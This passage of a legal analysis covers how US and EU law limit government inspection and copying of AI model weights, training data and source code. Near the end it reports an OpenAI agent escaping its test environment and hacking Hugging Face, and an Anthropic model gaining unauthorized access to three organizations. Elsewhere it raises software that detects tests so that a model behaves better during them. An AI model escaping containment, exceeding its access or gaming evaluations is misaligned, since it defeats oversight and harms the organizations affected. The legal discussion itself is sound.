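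Even a successful claim might bring little money, because courts measure compensation by the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. If a department secretly used a model to analyze its own documents, it might save a great deal while the developer lost only one customer.

### Entry to a data center as a taking

Inspectors who enter a data center interfere with a different kind of property, the site itself. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), fruit growers challenged a California regulation that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court held, six to three, that this was automatically a taking, because the state had taken the growers' right to keep people off their land. The limited duration of the access, at most about 4% of the year, affected only how much the state owed.

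Applied literally, this rule could require payment for almost every government inspection. Lewis & Clark Law School quotes a warning in Justice Breyer's dissent that the rule might reach food inspections and checks on preschools. The majority answered with three exceptions:

- An isolated trespass is a wrong for which the owner may be able to sue, but it isn't a taking.
- Owners never had a right to keep out officials conducting a lawful, reasonable search, so such a search takes nothing from them.
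- The government can require access in return for a permit, license or registration, if the access is closely related to the reasons for requiring the permit and roughly proportionate to the effects of the permitted activity.

The majority said that health and safety inspections should usually satisfy the last exception, and gave pesticides, medicines and nuclear materials as examples.

The permit exception only partly fits the hypothetical data center. The developer would get permission to release its model, but the inspectors would also enter property owned by the developer's landlord, which gets no permit. Congress could solve this by licensing large data centers. The exception for reasonable searches is simpler because it doesn't depend on anyone receiving a benefit. If the department gets an administrative warrant and stays within it, neither the landlord nor the developer should have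 a good takings claim over the visit.

Permanent equipment is a bigger problem. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), New York required landlords to let a cable company install its equipment, and the Supreme Court found a taking even though the cable on Jean Loretto's roof was only half an inch thick. A government camera bolted to a data center's wall for seven years would be similar. Compensation would probably be small, since New York's usual payment to landlords was $1. Congress could also require the operator to buy and install approved cameras itself, since the Court in *Loretto* treated rules that make landlords provide their own smoke detectors differently.

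If private auditors act for the government, their visits are searches, and reasonable searches aren't takings. If they act independently, they look more like the union organizers. The government could still point out that a safety audit concerns a risk to the public, unlike the organizers' visits.

### Penalties for officials and public-records requests

Under the Trade Secrets Act, an official who discloses a developer's secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. But the act doesn't generally cover outside contractors. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies can't sue under the act, although they can ask a court to stop an agency from disclosing their secrets unlawfully.

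The pesticide law that the Court considered in *Monsanto* is a better model for AI. Its criminal penalty for disclosure covers contractors as well as employees, and it forbids the EPA to give data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. An AI statute would need both rules, because a department might well hire outside specialists to test models, and some of them might have worked for a rival or want to later.

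People could also request a developer's materials under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal agencies' records. Its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, but the Court didn't decide whether the assurance is essential. Secret weights should qualify as trade secrets even without an assurance, but a written one would help protect other materials, such as notes on a model's design.

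Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold trade secrets but doesn't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act usually forbids the agency from disclosing them. Together, these laws give model weights good protection from public records requests.

People have a strong interest in test results that show whether a model can help with an attack. A short report that a model failed a safety test wouldn't let anyone copy the model, although the model's detailed answers might help someone misuse it. Congress should therefore set separate rules for the weights, the detailed answers and the general findings. Otherwise a developer could claim that an embarrassing result was a trade secret.

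### If the weights leak

These penalties may deter a careless official, but they can't recover a leaked file, and a court that orders one person to delete it can't find everyone else who has a copy. In February 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA models. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum, and people downloaded and shared copies that Meta had no realistic way to recover.

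The government has a poor record of protecting sensitive data. In 2015, it disclosed that hackers had stolen background records on 21.5 million people from the federal Office of Personnel Management. A department that held the weights of every leading American model would be an even more attractive target.

Compensation would be uncertain as well. The government wouldn't have authorized a theft by foreign hackers, so a court might well find no taking. The developer could try to sue for negligence. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), the D.C. Circuit let a drug company bring a tort claim after the Food and Drug Administration posted the company's manufacturing secrets on a website. A developer would have a harder case against a department that had been hacked, because the government is generally immune from lawsuits over policy choices and might argue that its security arrangements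 were such a choice.

The department's best reply is that thieves can also steal weights from developers. A well-guarded government laboratory might be safer than the developer's own servers, but it would still add to the total risk because it gives thieves a second place to steal the weights from. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one site. Over the seven years of S. 2938's program, the chance of a theft would be about 13% with one site and 25% with two, assuming the risks are independent.

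A leak could also harm the public, since criminals could remove the model's safeguards and use it in an attack. Paying the developer would not help the victims. This risk seems a strong objection to taking copies routinely, but not to testing a model where it already is.

### How opponents inspect training data in copyright suits

Courts already let a company's opponents examine its secrets in some cases. For patent cases, the federal court in San Francisco has a model order for reviewing source code. Under it, the company puts the code on a computer without an internet connection in a secure room. The other side's lawyers and experts can read it there and ask for paper copies of limited parts. People who see the most sensitive technical material can't help write patent applications in the same field for two years after the case ends.

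The same court approved similar rules for training data in September 2024, in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit by authors whose books OpenAI had allegedly used. The authors' lawyers and experts could inspect the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office on a secured computer with no internet access. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave phones and cameras outside. They could take notes but couldn't copy training data into them.

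These arrangements protect secrets well, but they let the company being investigated control the equipment. In the New York Times case, OpenAI gave the publishers two virtual machines (separate computing environments on shared hardware) to search its training data. In November 2024, the publishers reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data but lost the folder structure and some file names, so the publishers couldn't use it to show where their articles had gone and had to redo about a week's work. The publishers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, while OpenAI blamed a settings change they had requested.

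A secure room also cannot help inspectors if a company has already deleted the data. In mid-2022, before authors sued it, OpenAI deleted two large collections of books that it had used to train GPT-3. It said that it had stopped using them.

### The TRAIN Act

The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch first introduced in 2024, would let copyright owners get information about training data without first filing a lawsuit. Senator Marsha Blackburn included it in a much broader AI bill, *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos* (2026). That bill would also create a mandatory evaluation program for advanced AI, much like the one in S. 2938.

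Under Welch's proposal, a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained a model on her work could swear to that belief and ask a court clerk for a subpoena. The developer would have to provide copies of the works it had used or records that identified them. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise.

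A subpoena about one owner's work is much narrower than a demand for a whole training set. A novelist who learned that a developer had used her book would learn almost nothing about the developer's other sources. But no judge would review the request before the clerk issued the subpoena, and thousands of owners could combine their answers to work out which collections the developer had used.

Two of the proposal's features would suit a safety law. Inspectors often need only records, such as a list of the biology collections in a training set, so the text itself can stay with the developer. Congress could also replace daily fines with a presumption, rebuttable in court, that an untested model is dangerous. This would put less pressure on a developer with a genuine legal objection. The presumption would work best if it blocked the model's release, but it would do little to a developer that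 planned to use its model only internally.

### Methods for a government inspector

Inspectors should test a model's weights at the developer's offices and leave the model there. The copyright cases suggest that inspectors should also keep control of their own work, for example by saving their questions and results every day on an encrypted drive that the developer can't read. This would prevent a repeat of the loss in the New York Times case and stop the developer from training its next model to pass the same tests.

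A single secured computer may be enough to check for particular books, but a broad search of the hypothetical 68-terabyte training set would be slow. A machine reading 5 gigabytes a second would need almost four hours for each complete pass. For broad searches, the developer would have to provide a searchable index or a group of computers separated from its network. The judge's rejection of OpenAI's offer to search its own 20 million logs suggests that inspectors should run the searches themselves. The law should also require developers to keep their training data, or at least detailed records of it, for a fixed period after releasing a model.

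The patent rules would work for source code almost unchanged, since inspectors can read the relevant parts and print a few pages. The two-year restriction is also worth adapting. A former inspector could be barred for a time from similar technical work for a competing developer, because a confidentiality agreement is hard to enforce against someone who remembers a useful training method.

On-site testing works less well if the department suspects cheating, because the developer could connect inspectors to a safer model. Specialized hardware, such as the sealed chips that Scher and Thiergart describe, may eventually help. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that such hardware could also reliably report how a developer trained its model, but that protecting it from tampering needs more research. Until such chips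 exist, an inspector with good evidence of cheating may have to ask a judge for a copy of the model.

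## How European law limits digital inspections

Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to order AI developers to give it access to their model weights. It doesn't need a judge's approval first. European law limits this power mainly by requiring each demand to be proportionate and by letting the developer challenge the demand in court, usually after it has taken effect.

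### The proportionality test

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. Officials can interfere with them only if they meet three conditions:

1. A law must authorize the interference and be clear enough for people to foresee how officials might use it.
2. The interference must have a legitimate aim, such as public safety or the country's economic well-being.
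3. It must be "necessary in a democratic society", which means that it has to be proportionate to that aim.

The European Court of Human Rights applies this test to 46 countries. In *Minteh v. France*, the court accepted punishment for refusing to reveal a passcode. The EU hasn't joined the convention, but its Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a similar test that binds the Commission. EU judges usually ask whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a less intrusive one would work as well, and whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

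Companies can rely on Article 8 too. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), French competition investigators had entered the offices of 56 companies simultaneously, without a judge's approval, and taken thousands of documents. The human rights court held that a company's offices can count as its "home", and that French law had given the investigators too much freedom. Governments still have more leeway to inspect offices than people's houses.

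European judges usually accept that copying a company's data is an interference and focus on whether officials can justify it. The American dispute over whether copying weights is a seizure would therefore matter much less in Europe.

### What the AI Act lets officials demand from model developers

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law amended in July 2026, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and for AI systems, which include products such as chatbots built on those models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU.

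The Commission enforces the rules on models through its AI Office. Under *Article 91*, it can request the technical documents that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to check whether they are following the law. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of each request. The article doesn't mention training data, but the Commission could argue that it needs some of it to check a developer's account of where the data came from.

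Article 92 goes further and lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office can do this if the documents aren't enough to show whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The Commission can then request access to the model through "appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

The article doesn't mention weights, but the Commission's detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), say that access may include the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's state during a test, and to have "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". To keep its tests confidential, the Commission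 can require the developer to switch off any logging that would record them.

The rules don't say whether access to weights includes taking a copy, but another part of the AI Act expressly lets officials take copies during inspections of premises. A developer could argue that EU lawmakers would have used the same words in Article 92 if they had wanted the Commission to have copies of models. The Commission would answer that the phrase about employees' access covers copying, because a developer's employees can often copy the weights. The developer's reading seems better, because an employee who can copy a file for work usually isn't free to take it home.

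If a developer refuses a request for information or access, the Commission can fine it under *Article 101* up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. The implementing regulation allows at least 21 days for a written response and limits it to 50 pages, not counting annexes.

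### Inspections of AI systems

The July 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems. The Office can enter an operator's business premises in the EU, question staff, and examine and copy data. If the operator obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help and can call the police. A company that refuses to submit can also face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million for the company in the example above.

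These powers cover only some systems, but according to *Article 75*, those include most products that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. The AI Office might enter a developer's Dublin premises to investigate its chatbot and find the underlying model's weights on a server there. Weights are data, so the power to copy data could cover them if they were relevant to the investigation. But the amending regulation forbids the AI Office to use a general power to avoid the limits on a specific one, so a developer could argue that the AI Office may not use a chatbot inspection to get around Article 92.

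National authorities supervise most other AI systems. Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, they can get full access to the training data of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but only as far as they need it for their work. They can see the source code only if it is necessary to assess the system, and only after tests and audits based on the developer's data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to try less intrusive methods before it accesses source code to investigate a systemic risk.

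In December 2026, some of these powers are much more useful than others:

| Power | Status |
|---|---|
| Information about models (Article 91) | Available since August 2; the first requests went out on August 24 |
| Access to models (Article 92) | Available since August 2, with detailed rules in force since August 10; no order to hand over weights appears to be public |
| Inspections of AI systems (Article 75a) | Available since August 2, but the main duties for high-risk systems haven't begun |
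| Training data and source code of high-risk systems (Article 74) | Little to enforce until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives the starting date for inspections of AI systems, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives the starting date for the detailed rules on models. The AI Office can already use inspections to enforce the Act's bans. One of these bans, which took effect on December 2, covers systems designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

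Article 78 attaches a duty of confidentiality to all these powers and specifically protects trade secrets and source code. Officials may request only strictly necessary data, and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. The implementing regulation extends these duties to the outside experts the Commission appoints to test models. S. 2938 has no comparable rules on security or deletion.

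### The first requests

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls informal technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if those discussions aren't sufficient.

The AI Office's first formal requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency.

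A developer would be unwise to treat a request under Article 91 of the AI Act as optional, though the article's title could suggest that it is. In EU competition law, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple request", but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The AI Act follows the same rule for AI systems. For models, however, Article 91 doesn't distinguish simple requests from mandatory ones, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that fails to comply with a request.

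In October, the Commission announced it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests followed two incidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. The two companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

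*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act excludes research and testing on a model before the developer places it on the market. The Commission could reply that a developer's duty to manage a model's risks must begin before release, since some of the worst accidents may happen by then. If the exclusion applied, a developer could also refuse access to a model it had never released.

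In September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

### A shared server in Norway

No European court has ruled on a demand for model weights. The closest decision on copying a company's data is the European Court of Human Rights' ruling in *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013).

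In 2004, Norwegian tax officials auditing the company Kver asked to copy everything on a server it used. Kver agreed to let them look at the server but refused to give them a full copy, because the server belonged to another company, Bernh Larsen Holding, and other businesses stored data there. The officials then announced an audit of Bernh Larsen Holding. The companies handed over a backup tape but immediately filed a complaint, and the officials kept the tape sealed until the complaint was resolved.

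The companies argued that the copy would include irrelevant material, other businesses' files and employees' private emails. The court accepted that copying the server interfered with the companies' rights under Article 8, but ruled against them five to two. Norwegian law let officials examine business archives to find out which documents mattered for tax. If only the company chose the documents, officials could not check that it had chosen honestly. The companies had also stored their data on one server without clearly separating it, so they could have expected this problem.

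The judges were concerned that the officials hadn't needed a court's permission, but found the other safeguards sufficient. The companies had received notice well in advance and could object before anyone opened the tape. Their representatives could be present when the officials broke the seal. After the review, the officials had to destroy the copy and delete every trace of it from their computers.

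The ruling would help officials who wanted a training set, because a developer couldn't defeat the request simply by storing the set with unrelated data. It would help less with weights, which are a working product that can be worth billions. A tax office can't use a company's invoices to compete with it, and a thief who stole the backup tape would have obtained only old business records. Since proportionality depends on how much harm a measure may cause, copying a model needs a better justification and much stronger security than copying the tape did.

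The court also stressed that no employee had complained. The companies could cite their staff's privacy, but the court might have looked more closely at a claim from someone whose emails were on the tape. Similarly, chatbot users whose conversations are in a developer's files could bring stronger privacy claims than the developer could.

### Competition inspections

The Commission has far more experience of searching companies' computers in competition cases, where it looks for evidence of offenses such as price-fixing. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the AI Office's draft inspection powers to those in competition law, so judges are likely to consult competition rulings when companies challenge AI inspections.

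In January 2009, Commission inspectors visited Nexans, a French power cable maker they suspected of taking part in a cartel. They copied data from several employees' computers, put the copies in sealed envelopes and took them to Brussels. There they searched the data with Nexans's lawyers present, kept the documents they considered relevant and wiped the drives they had used. Nexans objected that the inspection rules allowed officials to examine records only at the company's offices, and to copy only records they had already found relevant.

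In *Nexans v. Commission* (2020), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected both arguments. It treated the full copy as an intermediate step in examining the records. Officials could finish the examination in Brussels if this made the inspection more effective or less disruptive, and if the company had the same protection there as at its own offices. The Commission would have to pay any extra costs the company could justify.

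Nexans had partly won an earlier case about the scope of the same inspection. The Commission had authorized a search for evidence about electric cables in general. In 2012 a lower EU court found that the Commission had reasonable grounds to suspect wrongdoing only in high-voltage cables, and ruled the inspection decision unlawful for other cables. European law therefore has something like the American particularity rule, even though no judge approves the inspection in advance.

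*Deutsche Bahn v. Commission* (2015) concerned officials who looked beyond the subject of an inspection. In 2011, the Commission inspected the German railway company's offices because it suspected unfair pricing of electricity for trains. Just before the inspection, the Commission told its inspectors about a separate complaint concerning one of the company's subsidiaries. The inspectors found documents related to that complaint, and the Commission used them to order two more inspections.

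The Court of Justice canceled the second and third inspection decisions because the officials had been told what else to look for. EU law lets officials start a new investigation if they come across evidence of another offense by accident, but this evidence wasn't found that way. The same rule would suit evaluations of AI models. If the Commission wanted to test whether a model could help make weapons, it shouldn't also tell its evaluators about a publisher's complaint that the developer had used pirated books.

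Deutsche Bahn lost its broader argument that a judge should have approved the inspections in advance. The Court of Justice held that review afterwards is enough if judges can fully examine the law and the facts. The European Court of Human Rights has taken a similar position but requires the later review to be effective. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), it ruled for a bakery company because Czech courts had never properly examined whether a competition inspection was necessary or how far it could go.

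### Emails on servers in China

A company can't avoid an EU inspection simply by keeping its data abroad. In April 2024, the Commission inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, to find out whether Chinese subsidies had given it an unfair advantage. The inspectors asked for several employees' mailboxes, which were on servers in China. Nuctech's European subsidiaries asked the EU courts to suspend the inspection, arguing that the Commission had no power over data in China and that handing over the mailboxes could break Chinese law.

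The president of the EU's General Court refused in August 2024, and the vice-president of the Court of Justice rejected an appeal in March 2025. The companies operated in the EU and had to obey its law. If storing data elsewhere could block an inspection, any company could escape one by moving its files. The companies also hadn't proved that Chinese law prevented them from complying.

These were decisions on whether to suspend the inspection, not final rulings on whether it was lawful. A judge grants a suspension only if the company has a plausible case and would otherwise suffer serious, irreparable harm before the main judgment. An AI developer might find the second condition easier to meet than Nuctech did, because leaked model weights cannot be recovered. It would still have to show that a leak was a real danger, and the Commission's security arrangements would be important evidence.

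### Police access to phones

European courts are stricter when officials want to see a person's private data. In *CG v. Bezirkshauptmannschaft Landeck* (2024), Austrian customs officers had found 85 grams of cannabis in a package. Police searched the home of the man it was addressed to and seized his phone. They tried twice to unlock it without permission from a court or prosecutor, but failed. They didn't tell him, and he learned of the attempts only when a police officer testified in court.

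The Court of Justice held that even an unsuccessful attempt to get into a phone must comply with EU data protection law for police. It refused to limit phone searches to serious crimes, because this would leave many offenses unpunished. But legislation must define which offenses can justify access, and each search must be proportionate. Except in urgent cases, a court or independent authority must approve the search first. Police must tell the phone's owner about the search once doing so would no longer endanger their investigation.

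Like *Riley*, the ruling requires independent approval but mainly protects people's private lives, so it is a weak precedent for model weights. The EU law that the judges applied covers authorities that investigate crimes, and the AI Office isn't one of them. Chatbot users could still cite the decision if the Commission asked for their conversations, which can reveal as much as a phone. The Commission would have to explain why it needed them.

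### A Commission request for weights or source code

Suppose the Commission suspects that the one-trillion-parameter model in the hypothetical order can help plan cyberattacks. To evaluate the model, the Commission orders the developer to provide the weights and source code. The developer is American, sells access to the model in the EU and keeps the weights in a Texas data center.

The developer might first argue that the Commission had no power to add weights to its detailed rules, because Article 92 mentions only source code. This argument seems weak, because the article refers to "appropriate technical means" in general and gives source code as an example, and evaluating a model often requires access to its weights.

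A developer ordered to hand over a copy of its model would do better to argue that the order covers more than the Commission needs. Evaluators can learn whether a model helps with cyberattacks by testing it on the developer's servers, with and without its safeguards. If this works as well as having a copy, an order for a copy fails the second part of the proportionality test. The Commission would need a specific reason to demand a copy, such as evidence that the developer had connected evaluators to a different model during an earlier test.

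The request for source code might fail at an earlier stage, because reading the code may not help the Commission achieve its aim. Training code usually reveals much less about a model's abilities than a test does. But if the Commission suspected that the developer's software detected tests and made the model behave better during them, it would have a good reason to read the code that runs the model.

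If the Commission can justify a copy, it could model its procedure on *Nexans*. The developer could encrypt the weights, and officials could take them to a secure laboratory, run the agreed tests, keep the results and erase the file. But Nexans's lawyers watched the officials search, whereas the AI rules let the Commission hide its tests from the developer. Secrecy prevents cheating but makes it hard for the developer to notice if officials test for something unrelated. The Commission could keep a complete record of the tests and show it to the developer or a court after the evaluation.

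The request would still apply even though the data center is in Texas. The AI Act covers the developer because it supplies the model in the EU, and *Nuctech* suggests that judges won't accept foreign storage as an excuse. But the Commission can't send officials into the data center without American permission, because its power to enter premises applies only within the EU. It would have to rely on remote access, fines and the threat of restricting the model in Europe.

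An American export control order like the one on Anthropic's models in June 2026 could make it illegal for a developer to give European officials access to its weights. The developer would have much clearer evidence of a legal conflict than Nuctech had, but an EU court might not accept this as an excuse. The Commission could reduce the conflict by appointing evaluators whom American law allows to work with the model. If the US government refused to allow any evaluators, the Commission might have to choose between trusting the developer's own tests and keeping the model off the European market.

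### How the result differs from American law

American law is stricter about what must happen before an inspection. Under *Patel*, most businesses can get a neutral review before the government punishes them for refusing, whereas the Commission can order access to a model on its own authority. The developer can respond before it is fined, but only to the Commission itself. The developer can also ask the EU courts to cancel the order, but the order stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

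A national judge must approve entry to a company's premises if that country's law requires it. Under the 2026 amendments, the judge can check whether the planned use of force is arbitrary or excessive but can't reconsider whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can decide whether the AI Office's decision was lawful. An American judge reviewing an application for an administrative warrant would have more freedom to refuse it.

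European law is probably stricter than American law about how much officials can take. Under *Morton Salt*, American agencies don't have to use the least intrusive method, but an EU court can cancel an order if an equally good, less intrusive test is available. A developer that objected only to copying its weights might therefore have a better case in an EU court than in an American one. The advantage may be small in practice, because EU judges often defer to the Commission on complex technical questions, and the developer would have to persuade them that testing on its own servers was as good.

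EU remedies can be powerful but slow. If the courts cancel an inspection decision, the Commission can't use the evidence it obtained under that decision. The courts can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. But Deutsche Bahn waited four years for its final judgment, and Nexans received its last one eleven years after the inspection, by which time an AI model would be long out of date.

A developer could also claim damages if the Commission let the developer's weights leak. In *Adams v. Commission* (1985), the Commission had failed to protect the identity of Stanley Adams, who had reported his employer's illegal business practices. Swiss authorities arrested him, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody. The Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay only half of his losses because he had also been careless. If hackers stole the weights, the developer would have to prove a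 serious failure of security, which could be difficult if the Commission had followed its own rules.
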